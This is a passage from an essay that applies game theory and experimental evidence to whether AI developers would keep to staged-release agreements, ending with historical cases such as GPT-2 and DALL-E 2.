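If b is 10 and d is 15, the right-hand side is one third.

| Stages before the others notice (m) | Lowest p at which keeping to the schedule pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.83 |

Shorter stages don't help by themselves. If rivals need six months to discover a hidden training run, then with six-month stages m is 1 and p has to be at least 0.33. With two-month stages, m is 3 and p has to be at least 0.69, and with monthly stages p has to be at least 0.83. All three rows of the table describe a developer with the same patience, because multiplying the value of money by 0.69 for every two months of waiting, or by 0.83 for every month, multiplies it by about 0.33 over six months.

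The same condition can be written in calendar time. If a year's wait multiplies the value of a payoff by w, and the detection lag is L years, the developer keeps to the schedule if w^L ≥ 1 − b/d. The number of stages does not appear in this condition, so finer stages help only if they reveal a breach sooner, for example because an outside evaluator reports at the end of each one. Replacing an annual report with a quarterly one could cut the lag from a year to three months. Weekly reports would not shorten it further if the evaluator still needed three months to recognize the forbidden run.

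With b at 10 and d at 15, a developer that values next year's payoffs at half of today's will keep to the schedule if the lag is no more than about 19 months. If it values them at only a tenth, perhaps because it expects the contest to be over by then, the limit is under six months. If defecting also yields 30 per stage instead of 15, the limit falls to about two months.

It is harsh to assume that developers earn nothing after a breach. They would more likely go back to racing and earn some smaller amount, c, per stage. The condition then becomes p^m ≥ (d − b) / (d − c), which is harder to meet because the punishment is milder.

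Qi's model of release timing gives values for all three payoffs. Two developers that wait together split the market equally, and one that releases just before the agreed date gets the first-mover share, α. Once they are racing, each earns only a follower's share, 1 − α. The right-hand side is then (α − ½) / (2α − 1), which equals one half whatever α is. A larger α makes cheating more attractive, but it also lowers the payoff from the race that follows, and the two effects cancel.

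If each stage is one generation of models and rivals respond in the next, both developers will keep waiting as long as the next generation matters at least half as much as the present one. That isn't a demanding condition for companies that expect to compete for years. If rivals take three generations to respond, p, the weight of each generation relative to the one before, has to be at least 0.79. The calculation assumes that a one-day lead wins the whole first-mover share, which favors defecting, but it also assumes that the injured developer goes back to racing, which favors waiting.

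### Punishing and cheating in small steps

Schelling applied the same idea to threats. If a donor country threatens to end all aid over a small misuse of funds, the recipient may not believe it, since ending the aid would hurt both sides. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is more believable, and the donor can prove it is serious without doing much damage. Similarly, if one developer gave 50 customers access before the schedule allowed it, the others could each do the same rather than abandon the schedule.

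A party to an agreement can also cheat in small steps. Schelling warned that this works well against an opponent whose only response is a large one, because no single step is serious enough to trigger it. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* call this salami tactics and apply it to the American threat to fight if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe. Staged release gives developers many chances to do the same. A company can expand a small group of vetted users to several hundred, or switch on a restricted function for "testing" and leave it on. Its rivals are unlikely to end a valuable agreement over any one of these changes.

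Schelling proposed tying agreements and threats to acts that everyone can see, even if the exact line is arbitrary. For example, an employer who can't measure a salesman's effort pays a commission on sales. A limit of 200 organizations during the restricted stage would also be arbitrary, but an evaluator could count the organizations. Schelling also suggested penalizing preparations, such as by threatening a man who might kick a dog with a small punishment for each step he takes toward the dog. In a release schedule, the preparations might be signing up customers months before a launch is due.

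### Contributions that nobody can take back

A separate body of theory explains why cooperation might have to be gradual even when everyone can see everything. It begins with joint projects in which partners can't recover the money they put in. In *Joint Projects Without Commitment*, by Admati and Perry (1991), two partners take turns contributing until the project is complete. Some projects that are worth their cost never get finished because the partners can't commit to future payments.

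The same paper finds an efficient alternative, the "subscription game", in which partners make pledges and pay only once the pledges cover the whole cost. Developers could imitate this by each promising to hold back a model for three months if every rival promises the same. This would remove the fear of waiting alone at the start, but it wouldn't stop anyone from giving up halfway through, because a three-month wait, unlike a payment, can't be completed all at once.

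Marx and Matthews (2000) let the partners contribute simultaneously over many rounds and found that very patient partners can come close to the best result. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, solved a two-partner version exactly. Suppose each dollar paid in is worth 60 cents to each partner. It is worth $1.20 to the pair, but neither would pay it alone. If the discount factor is two thirds or less, nobody contributes anything. At 0.9, each partner can pay 26% of its share in the first round, 19% in the second, 14% in the third and less in each later round. At 0.7, the first payment is less than 5%.

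Lockwood and Thomas explain the gradual pace with a more general model, in which two players can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. A player who has been cheated can therefore retaliate only by refusing to raise its own level further. If both players were supposed to go straight to full cooperation, neither would have any further increase to withhold, so each would prefer to let the other cooperate alone.

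In one numerical example, a player's payoff in each round is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Both would do best if each chose a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the best they can sustain is to start at 0.4, move to 0.5, then 0.56 and 0.59, and keep rising toward 0.8 without reaching it. Most of the loss relative to full cooperation comes from the slow start, since each player's payoff per round is 0.48 at a level of 0.8, compared with 0.50 at a level of 1.

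That loss disappears as the rounds get shorter. In this model a player always notices a refusal after one round, so shorter rounds mean faster detection, and finer stages do help when detection is faster.

However, if a large part of the benefit arrives only when cooperation is complete, the players never get that part, no matter how patient they are. In one example, their average payoff approaches 0.5, while full cooperation would give them 1.5. A pacing agreement could have this problem if its safeguards were nearly useless until every developer had fully adopted them.

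Lockwood and Thomas's model doesn't fit staged release well, because it treats cooperation as irreversible. Here the act that is hard to undo is defection, which means releasing an AI model. Cooperating means waiting, and a developer can stop waiting whenever it likes. Its rivals can therefore punish a breach by releasing their own models, without needing to keep some cooperation in reserve as a reward. Lockwood and Thomas find that being able to reverse some cooperation helps, because it allows stronger punishment. If the players are patient enough, they can cooperate fully from the beginning. This argument for gradualism therefore gives two patient developers no reason to build up slowly to a long wait.

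A breach does more harm to everyone else because a release can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights early, its rivals can punish it, but they can't restore the agreement for that model. They may also add to the harm by publishing their own weights in response. Threatening to do this might deter a breach very well, but carrying out the threat could be terrible.

Time spent waiting is a contribution that a developer can't take back, which gives developers a different reason for caution. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) studies negotiations that either side can leave at any time. Concessions have to be gradual if each one leaves the other side better off when talks collapse, and if a collapse is worse overall than an agreement.

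Both assumptions seem reasonable for a developer in the lead. While the leader waits, the follower can improve its own model, which puts it in a stronger position if they later return to racing. A leader that offers a six-month wait all at once may give away its whole lead before learning whether the follower will do anything in return. If it offers two weeks at a time, it can stop after losing only two weeks. Of the models of irreversible contributions, Compte and Jehiel's best fits a developer that is ahead.

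### Paying in instalments

The leader's fear of giving something away and getting nothing for it resembles the hold-up problem in economics. A seller makes an investment that benefits a buyer, who can keep the benefit without paying because no court can enforce payment. If the seller had to invest everything at once, it would invest nothing. In Pitchford and Snyder's *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment* (2004), the seller instead invests a little, waits for payment, and then invests a little more. The buyer pays because otherwise the seller will stop investing.

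In their example, a total investment of k is worth 2√k to the buyer, so the ideal investment is 1, which leaves a net gain of 1. After each instalment, the relationship has a 10% chance of ending for reasons neither side controls. Their formula gives the following sequence.

| Instalment | Size | Total invested | Share of the ideal gain if it ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 70% |
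| 2 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 81% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 86% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 91% |

The instalments have to shrink because the buyer has less and less future investment to lose. If one instalment were too large compared with everything still to come, the buyer would keep it and refuse to pay. For the same reason, there can't be a final instalment that both sides know about in advance. As the chance of an accidental ending approaches zero, the total gain approaches the ideal.

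Pitchford and Snyder point to government contracts that are similarly split into stages, including ones for passenger rail in Atlanta and affordable housing in Baltimore. The client can end the arrangement after any stage if it dislikes the contractor's work, so the contractor has a reason to do good work even where the contract doesn't spell out what that means.

Their solution requires small, visible steps, and each side must be able to stop after any of them. Two developers could come close to this by exchanging information about their training runs, each disclosing a little more once the other has reciprocated. They could also trade short delays in releasing models, since each can see whether the other's model is on sale. Publishing weights doesn't meet these requirements, because the developer hands over the whole model at once and has nothing left to withhold.

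Even where the model fits, its shrinking steps are awkward for safety, because developers would make their largest sacrifices first, while people worried about increasingly capable models would presumably want longer waits later. Pitchford and Snyder mention one setting where later steps can be larger. When a venture capitalist's early investments build up collateral, its bargaining position improves over time, which allows larger instalments later. A developer that waits for its rivals gains no collateral, and its position worsens if they catch up in the meantime.

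### Starting small with a rival you don't trust

Everything so far assumes that each developer knows what the other wants, but in practice a developer may not know whether its rival sincerely prefers to wait or is only looking for a chance to get ahead. Schelling recommended practicing on minor bargains before a major one, so that each side could show it understood the value of trust.

Watson formalized this idea in papers from 1999 and 2002. As *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) summarizes it, partners who can leave at any time may start with a little cooperation and increase it over time. If one turns out to be untrustworthy, the other finds out while there is little to lose.

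This works only if an untrustworthy partner actually cheats while the stakes are small, and it may prefer to wait. With b = 10 and d = 15 again, and cheating discovered after one stage, a developer with p = 0.2 is too impatient to cooperate indefinitely. If it cheats now, it gets 15. If it cooperates now and cheats in the next stage, it gets 10 plus 0.2 × 15 × g, where g is the size of the next stage relative to this one. Cheating now is better for it if g is below 1.67. If the next stage is twice as large, waiting gives it 16, so it cooperates now and cheats later.

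Small tests reveal an untrustworthy partner only if the stakes rise slowly. A release schedule could expand restricted access from 100 organizations to 150 and then to 225, but moving from restricted to general access might multiply the number of users by thousands. The value of the next model is even harder to control. A developer that kept every promise during the restricted stage might have been waiting until breaking one was worthwhile, especially if it expected a later model to determine which developer wins.

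Starting small also conflicts with the advice to make contributions shrink. Growing steps help when developers don't know one another's intentions, while shrinking steps address a different problem, where developers know that everyone would cheat if too little future cooperation were left to lose. Both problems could easily exist at once, so no single shape of schedule is best. A sensible compromise might be to begin with short waits that anyone can verify, lengthen them gradually, and avoid setting a final date.

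### Experiments with rising stakes

Ye and colleagues tested gradual increases in stakes on 256 people, mostly students, at Renmin University in Beijing in 2010. The participants played 12 rounds in 64 groups of four. In each round, every participant had 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to the group. If all four gave, each got back double the stake. If anyone didn't give, those who had given lost their stake.

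The experimenters compared three schedules of stakes, with 18 groups in each. The top stake was 14 points, or 12 in a few sessions. Some groups faced the high stake throughout. Others played for 2 points in the first six rounds, then jumped straight to the high stake. In the gradual groups, the stake rose by 2 points each round, from 2 to 12, and then stayed at 14. All groups faced the same high stake in the last six rounds.

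| How the stake rose | Groups in which all four gave in the final round |
|---|---|
| Gradually | 11 of 18 (61.1%) |
| Low, then a sudden jump | 6 of 18 (33.3%) |
| High from the start | 3 of 18 (16.7%) |

Starting with a low stake wasn't enough. Groups that had only practiced with 2 points often failed to cooperate when the stake jumped to 14. A series of small increases gave people a reason to believe that their partners would also take the next step. There were few groups, but the differences were large.

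In the experiment, giving was worthwhile only if a participant thought there was at least a 50% chance that all three others would give. If the others were equally reliable and decided independently, each had to be about 79% likely to give. With seven partners, each would have to be almost 91% likely to give. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber (2006) in which groups that grew gradually coordinated better than groups that were large from the start. That might be a reason to start a release schedule with two or three developers and add others later.

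Some of the trust carried over to strangers. After 12 rounds, the experimenters mixed everyone into new groups, and people from the gradual groups were at first 12.2 percentage points more likely to give than people from the other groups. They became less likely to give once they saw that their new partners weren't doing the same. A developer that had good experiences with one agreement might likewise be more willing to try another, but a few disappointments could undo this.

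The participants were playing an assurance game, so their only problem was a lack of confidence in each other. They learned the result of every round immediately and earned about $3 for the whole experiment. The results are encouraging for developers that would prefer to wait together, but they don't show what happens when a developer can gain by betraying the others.

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) studied that harder case by having participants play a prisoner's dilemma twice, with the total stakes fixed but the split between the two rounds varying. According to Ye and colleagues, both the theory and the experiment favored putting more of the stakes in the second round, but people didn't cooperate much in whichever round had the high stakes. Ye and colleagues suggest that the results were weaker than their own because participants could free ride. The result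 is worrying for general release if opening a well-tested model early resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

Some evidence suggests that splitting a contribution also helps for reasons unrelated to trust. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) found that people gave more to a shared project over several rounds than in a single round, as Schelling would have predicted. But they gave about as much when they couldn't see between rounds what the others had contributed, so they can't have been testing one another's good faith. Dividing a contribution may make it feel smaller, which would help less with a company that calculates what it stands to lose.

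Abrupt change sometimes works better than gradual change. Offerman and van der Veen (2013) studied whether a subsidy could revive cooperation in groups where it had already failed. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it all at once worked better than phasing it in. If developers are already racing, a small first step might not change their minds.

The closest test of the detection lag is *A Continuous Dilemma*, by Friedman and Oprea (2012). Pairs of participants played a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. When they could change their choices at any moment and see the other's choice immediately, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions of the game. When the minute was divided into eight periods, they cooperated less than half as often, but with one-second periods, cooperation came close to the level in continuous play. In one-shot games, cooperation was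 close to zero.

In that experiment, dividing the minute into shorter periods also let each player respond faster. Developers can similarly respond quickly to a rival's public launch if they keep their own models ready to release. But when training and internal use are hidden, even weekly stages would leave developers close to the one-shot game, because a rival might finish its next model before anyone knew to respond.

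## When does a schedule invite early moves instead?

Fast detection doesn't prevent early moves under every schedule. Suppose two developers can each see everything the other does, and they have agreed on ten stages. Each developer earns 10 per stage while both keep to the agreement. A developer that breaks it alone gets 15 in that stage, and its rival gets nothing. If both break it in the same stage, they get 2 each. Any breach ends the agreement, and neither earns anything more from it. Later stages count as much as earlier ones.

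### The last stage

In the tenth stage, if its rival keeps the agreement, a developer gets 15 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If the rival breaks it, the developer gets 2 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. Neither developer can punish a breach in a later stage, so both break the agreement.

Both developers can foresee this in the ninth stage. Waiting is worth 10 now and 2 in the tenth stage, or 12 in all, while breaking the agreement is worth 15. So they break it in the ninth stage, and the same comparison of 12 with 15 then applies in the eighth, the seventh, and so on. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It implies that both developers break the agreement in the first stage and earn 2 each instead of 100.

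A schedule for a single model has a last stage, because nobody has anything left to withhold once the model is open to everyone, but an agreement that also covers later models has no obvious end.

The simplest remedy is to leave the end uncertain. With these payoffs, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another stage is always at least one in three. But there can't be a known maximum number of stages. If everyone knows there can't be more than ten, the agreement unravels backward from the tenth, even if the developers will probably never reach it.

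Neyman proved in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a much smaller doubt can be enough. Backward induction requires common knowledge of the number of stages, which means that both developers know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without limit. A very slight departure from this makes cooperation possible but not certain, since two developers that expect each other to cheat will still cheat.

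A government could also enforce the last stage. If nobody can break the tenth stage, a developer in the ninth compares 15 now with 10 now and 10 later, so it waits, and the earlier stages hold too. But this works only if a developer that breaks the ninth stage loses the benefits of the tenth. If the law guarantees everyone 10 at the end regardless of what they did before, breaking the ninth stage is worth 25 and keeping it is worth 20. The ninth stage then becomes the last one a developer can break. A mandatory test before general release, applied equally to every developer, could have this flaw.

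Making each stage smaller than the one before doesn't remove the incentive to defect, because there is still a last stage, but it makes that incentive easier to outweigh. If the first stage is worth 10 and each later stage is worth 60% of the one before, the tenth is worth only about 0.10, and a developer gains 0.05 by breaking the agreement there. Even slight embarrassment might outweigh that gain, and then the whole agreement holds. With ten equal stages, the embarrassment would have to outweigh a gain of 5. However, the agreement with shrinking stages is worth about 25 to each developer instead of 100, and real release schedules usually end with the largest step.

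The remaining remedy is uncertainty about the rival. Suppose each developer thinks the other might be sincere, meaning it will keep to the schedule as long as nobody else breaks it. An opportunist can cheat in the ninth stage and get 15, or it can collect 10 and cheat in the tenth, which yields another 15 against a sincere rival but only 2 against another opportunist. Waiting is better if the rival is at least 23% likely to be sincere, so even two opportunists would keep to the schedule for the first nine stages. If the chance is just over 17%, they keep to it for the first eight and mostly cheat in the ninth.

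In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed how this kind of uncertainty can make cooperation rational in a game with a known end. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well.

This is the most realistic of the four remedies, because developers are unsure about one another. But a developer's clean record through eight stages would be little evidence of how it would act in the last two.

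### Do people reason backward?

Few people followed this logic when McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) tested it in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. The game had two players and two pots of money, one four times as large as the other. The players took turns either taking the larger pot or passing. Taking it ended the game and left the smaller pot for the other player, while passing doubled both pots. The shorter version had four turns.

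| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4 the second player gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so theory predicts that they will take. The first player should therefore take on turn 3, the second player on turn 2, and the first player on turn 1. But according to EconPort's *The Centipede Game*, the first player took the money immediately in only 7% of the four-turn games and 1% of the six-turn games. With higher payoffs, they did so in 15%.

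The Caltech magazine article *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (Engineering & Science, 1994) reports that the 138 students played in seven sessions and that nobody met the same opponent twice. Only one student took the money at every opportunity, while nine always passed. Most students passed on their first move and became more likely to take as the pots grew.

Passing doesn't require much trust in this game. On turn 1, a player who passes risks losing 20 cents for the chance to gain $1.20, which is a good bet if there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the opponent will pass too. The stages of a release schedule won't usually double in value, so a developer would need more confidence that its rivals will also wait.

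McKelvey and Palfrey first explained the results much as Kreps and colleagues had, by proposing that a few players are altruists and that selfish players imitate them for a while to keep the pots growing. To test this, they ran a version in which the total amount of money stayed fixed. The pots started out equal and became less equal with each pass, so an altruist had no reason to pass either. More than half of the games still continued past the first move, although all the games ended early. With Mark Fey, they then proposed that people make mistakes, and that other people know this and wait to take advantage.

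If careless errors explain the cooperation, developers shouldn't count on it. A company deciding when to release a model worth billions will probably make fewer of them than a student playing for 40 cents. Even the students' games tended to end sooner as they learned. Cox and James repeated the experiment in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) and found somewhat faster unravelling. In *Competitive centipede games* (2015), Krockow, Pulford and Colman found that players also cooperated less when the final outcome paid everyone nothing, or when the payoffs were more unequal.

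Developers who know which stage is last will probably keep to an agreement for a while and start to cheat as the end approaches, although theory predicts that they will break it on the first day.

### One stage worth more than all the others

An agreement with no last stage can still fail if one stage is much more valuable than the rest. If each stage counts 0.8 times as much as the one before (p = 0.8), keeping to the schedule from now on has a continuation value of 50. That is more than the 15 a developer would get by breaking the agreement in an ordinary stage. But if the developer could get 60 by breaking it in one particular stage, it would do better to break the agreement when that stage arrives.

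| What a breaker gets in the stage | Lowest p at which waiting pays |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

A slightly more patient developer would resist a stage worth 60, but hardly any company is patient enough to resist one worth 1,000.

If both developers know when the large stage will arrive, they also have reason to break the agreement in the earlier stages. They will race for the large prize whether or not they have kept the agreement until then, so the race gives them no reason to keep it. The stage just before the race therefore becomes a last stage, where a developer gets 15 for breaking the agreement and 10 for keeping it. As before, the same reasoning then applies to each earlier stage. The agreement would collapse even faster if breaking it early gave a developer a head start on the large prize.

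Developers are less likely to break the agreement in the earlier stages if nobody knows when the large one will come. With p at 0.8, they will keep to an ordinary stage as long as the chance that the large stage comes next is at most about 58%. They will still break the agreement when the large stage comes. To prevent that, the agreement would have to raise what each developer earns by waiting in that stage from 10 to at least 20, for example by sharing some of the benefits.

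A model that can automate AI research is the obvious candidate for such a stage. A developer could use it to build a better model, then use that model to build an even better one, so getting there first might be worth many times what an ordinary release earns. Rivals would also be slow to notice, because none of this requires a release.

This stage would be hard to divide into smaller ones, because a developer that has the model on its own servers can use it for everything at once. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays such use without making it less valuable.

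There are several reasons to doubt that the stage would be worth so much. Research also needs computing power and slow experiments, and better ideas alone wouldn't remove those limits. Models might take over research a few tasks at a time, so that no single stage is worth 60 when the others are worth 15. And if several developers reached the stage within weeks of each other, being first would be worth much less.

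The danger of such a model could also make a developer hesitate to use it early. Suppose the prize is 60, the continuation value is 50, and losing control of the model would mean a loss of 100 for the developer. A 7% chance of losing control is then enough to make waiting better, which is the assurance game again. But the danger deters only a developer that believes in it, and one that thinks the chance is 2% will go ahead.

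### A date for rivals to beat

When the release date is published, every developer knows exactly how early it must release to get ahead of the others, and a rival that expects this will want to release slightly earlier still. In the example based on Qi's model, with α at 0.6, undercutting remains worthwhile from the agreed date of 2.40 years back to 0.72 years, when the race would have started without an agreement.

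Roth and Xing (1994), in *Jumping the Gun*, found the same pattern in several dozen markets, most of them for hiring young professionals. Employers wanted to wait until they knew how good the candidates were, but each also wanted to make an offer before its competitors did. In some of these markets, hiring gradually moved earlier until people were signing contracts two years before they would start work.

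American federal judges hired their law clerks around graduation in the 1950s, but by the end of the 1980s many were hiring students more than a year in advance. In 1990 most circuits (regional appeals courts) agreed to make no offers before noon on May 1. Three circuits declined, and some of the others agreed only if every circuit did. A few judges called candidates early. Those students then called judges they preferred, which set off more early offers. In the Washington, D.C. circuit, almost all hiring was over by 12:15. In a survey afterwards, 52 of 65 judges reported that somebody had hired, before noon, a candidate they wanted. The judges set no date for the following year.

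Alex Kozinski, a judge who opposed a common date, explained why some people will always want to move early. Judges on famous courts can wait because most candidates would choose them anyway, but a less famous judge can compete by making an offer first. Similarly, if a developer expects to lose when everyone releases on the same day, accepting a common date would mean giving up its best chance of winning customers.

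Threats of heavy penalties failed to stop early deals in American college football. After the regular season, businesses called bowls each stage a game between two invited teams, and they want the best teams available. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) banned invitations before a certain date and threatened offenders with a one-year suspension. In 1990 the date was November 24, but the most important deals became public 13 days earlier and escaped punishment because they were "informal". One bowl had signed Notre Dame when it was the top team in the country, but Notre Dame finished the season fifth. Another had signed Virginia, which dropped out of the top 25 in one of the two national polls. The NCAA gave up. The next year the bowls' own association threatened fines of $250,000, and the bowls moved early again.

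Perhaps the most discouraging figures come from Japan, where companies, universities and government ministries repeatedly agreed on recruiting dates from the 1970s on, and companies got around them by promising jobs informally. In a 1984 survey of major companies, 88.4% wanted the agreement to continue and 87.7% admitted breaking it, so at least three quarters must have done both. A developer's support for a slower pace is similarly poor evidence that it will wait.

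A developer can launch a model early on its own, whereas a law firm can hire a student early only if the student accepts. But customers still have to sign up, and that may matter. Niederle and Roth, in *Market Culture*, noticed that early dealing is common in markets where employers can demand an immediate answer and candidates can't back out later. An early offer is worth much less if the candidate remains free to leave. Similarly, a developer gains less by launching early if customers can switch models easily than if it can tie them to long contracts before the agreed date.

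### What stopped the creep

Setting a date rarely worked by itself. By 1944, American hospitals were hiring new doctors two years before they graduated. The following year, medical schools began refusing to release information about students before a set date. Hospitals didn't want to hire people they knew nothing about, so they waited, and hiring moved later, to the final year. The schools succeeded because they controlled the information hospitals needed to hire early.

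Because all the hospitals made offers at the same time, they wanted quick answers so that they could approach their next choice before another hospital did. In 1945 students had ten days to decide, but by 1949 even 12 hours seemed too long. In 1952 the hospitals adopted a central system that paired students with hospitals using ranked lists submitted by both.

Matching worked when it removed the reason to make private deals. A match is "stable" if no student and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got. In Britain, regional health authorities each designed their own system, which created a natural experiment. Early hiring stopped in Edinburgh and Cardiff, which used stable systems. Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield used unstable ones, and students and employers there kept making secret agreements in advance. By the time these three regions abandoned their systems, students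 and employers had privately arranged up to 80% of positions.

Two small British markets, with about 100 positions each, did well with systems that could produce unstable matches. Roth and Xing mention the participants' continuing relationships with one another as one possible reason. This is encouraging for AI, where the few companies that matter deal with one another all the time. But the football bowls and teams also dealt with one another year after year, and their good relationships mainly helped them honor their secret early deals.

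Strict enforcement could work too. College teams may not sign high-school athletes before a date fixed to the minute, and the NCAA enforced this rule much better than it enforced its bowl date. Japan's government was less successful. Its threat to name companies that recruited early drove recruiting further underground, and the government stopped monitoring them from 1982.

Even stable matching didn't prevent all early moves. Toronto law firms began hiring students for summer jobs well before the official match, and most of those students later returned to the same firm. The rule covered only one step of hiring, so firms competed at the step before it. Developers could do the same under an AI schedule that covered only releases.

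No central system could assign customers to AI models, so matching itself wouldn't work here, but the principle behind it still applies. The markets that stopped the creep toward earlier dates usually did so by making an early move less profitable or harder to carry out, and an agreed date alone did neither.

### Developers that never joined

An outsider can undermine an agreement without breaking any promise. In 1989, American radiation oncology programs started a central match for about 150 training positions. Around 120 were included. The programs offering the other 30 to 35, apparently including some of the most competitive positions, stayed outside and were free to make early offers. Many candidates left the match to accept them. More programs withdrew in the second year, and more candidates left. By 1993 the specialty had joined the larger national match, where it listed 139 positions.

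Outsiders who hold about a fifth of the positions can thus put a whole agreement at risk. Roth and Xing describe the same pressure in Toronto, where a few firms left the match to make early offers and their competitors felt they had to follow.

The effect on a developer depends on whose customers the outsider takes. Suppose an outsider releases a strong model while the members of an agreement are waiting, and each member's earnings per stage fall from 10 to 5. A member that breaks the agreement can still earn 15, because it can compete with the outsider once it releases its own model. If the others notice a breach after one stage, the lowest p at which waiting is worthwhile rises from 0.33 to 0.67. If they take three stages to notice, it rises from 0.69 to 0.87. In the three-stage case, a developer with p at 0.8 would keep to the schedule before the outsider arrived and break it afterwards.

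If a developer outside the agreement reduced everyone's earnings by the same proportion, say by half, including those of a developer that broke the schedule, the financial temptation to break it wouldn't change, though waiting could still become pointless for safety. Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models are the most obvious outsiders to an agreement among American developers.

Members can have a reason to move early even before the outsider arrives. If they expect it within a stage or two, they have less future cooperation to protect, as they would if the agreement had a known end.

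Moving early can also backfire on an outsider. A group of major bowls and conferences agreed to wait until the end of the 1992 season to sign teams. The Blockbuster Bowl, a newcomer outside the group, signed Penn State in May, before the season began. Penn State finished 21st, while the bowls that waited got a game between the top two teams. A developer that rushes out an unfinished model may also do badly, but that doesn't help rivals that have already panicked and released theirs.

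### A race in the laboratory

In *Preemption Games* (2008), later published in the *American Economic Review*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea studied what happens when people race without any agreement. They recruited 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched the value of an investment fluctuate on a screen, with a tendency to rise, and could seize the investment at any moment by pressing the space bar. The reward was the investment's value minus a private cost, which the computer drew at random between 50 and 80. The opportunity could also disappear without warning.

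The students first played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, for a total of 600 three-way contests. In a group, whoever invested first got the whole reward. Students playing alone waited until the investment had reached a median value of about 80, or about 87 in sessions where waiting was more valuable. In groups, the median was 66 or 67.

Making waiting more valuable led students to wait longer when they played alone, but it made no detectable difference when they played against rivals. Groups invested at about the same value in both kinds of session. If the race between developers were this severe, safety testing that made a model better by launch day would do little to persuade them to wait.

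The students also became less patient with practice. At first they waited for a profit of about 7 or 8 points before investing, but over the 25 rounds this fell to roughly 4 in one set of sessions and 3 in the other. The student with the lowest cost still invested first about 80% of the time.

AI developers are under less pressure to move first than the players in this game, because the second company to release still gets customers and the companies can talk to one another and see one another's launches. The players didn't learn when their rivals had invested until the round ended, which is closer to the situation with hidden training. This game makes waiting look too hard, while the centipede game probably makes it look too easy, since the pots doubled with every pass.

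Both experiments used stakes far smaller than those AI developers face, which limits what they can show about developers' behavior. The students in *Preemption Games* earned an average of $19.56, and one centipede player left with $75, while a developer could lose its company. Larger stakes could make people more careful about provoking a race or more eager to win it. The centipede results weakly support the second possibility, because players took the money immediately more often when the payoffs were higher.

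Laboratory experiments are best at showing how a rule change affects behavior, because everything else stays the same. They can show that adding rivals makes people move earlier, but not how many weeks earlier a company would release a model. Football bowls, law firms and Japanese employers are better evidence for that, since they had real money at stake and years of experience with the same competitors. These cases may make the problem look more common than it is, because Roth and Xing were looking for markets with timing problems. They note that many similar markets seem to manage without special rules.

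## What have rivals done when one developer held a model back?

Rivals have mostly carried on with releases already under way. When they copied a developer that held back, they usually restricted a dangerous function and still released the rest of the model. There are only a few cases, most of them from 2026. The developers had not agreed on a release schedule in any of them, so there was no agreement from which a rival could defect.

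### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the other three in May, August and November. OpenAI had explained its method well enough for others to build their own copies.

At first, most groups that built models like GPT-2 followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish a replica, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a model as large as GPT-2's biggest version. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington were staging their own releases in a similar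 way.

Two days after that report, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a full-size replica. They trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and they argued that withholding such a model did little good when so many people could make one. OpenAI waited another 11 weeks before publishing its own largest version, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

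Several groups had copied the restriction without any contract or penalty, but one group that disagreed was enough to end it. Gokaslan and Cohen weren't selling anything, so market share wasn't their motive. A frontier model now costs far too much for two graduates to replicate, so fewer people could do what they did.

### DALL-E 2 and an unreleased Claude

OpenAI took a similar approach in April 2022 with DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It gave access first to a small group of testers, then to people on a waiting list. This time it had commercial rivals. Midjourney opened its image generator to the public in July, and by late August anyone could download Stable Diffusion. OpenAI dropped the waiting list on September 28, almost six months after it first showed the model.

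Competition from Stable Diffusion may have shortened the last stage of OpenAI's release by months or not at all. OpenAI had begun inviting a million people from its waiting list in July, a month before Stable Diffusion came out, and it credited the final step to better safety filters. Google had announced a comparable generator, Imagen, in May and kept it closed all summer while its rivals opened theirs.

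Anthropic was also holding back a model in 2022. According to NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT*, Amodei says the company kept an early version of Claude private before ChatGPT came out because it feared starting an arms race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei put the delay at roughly six months.

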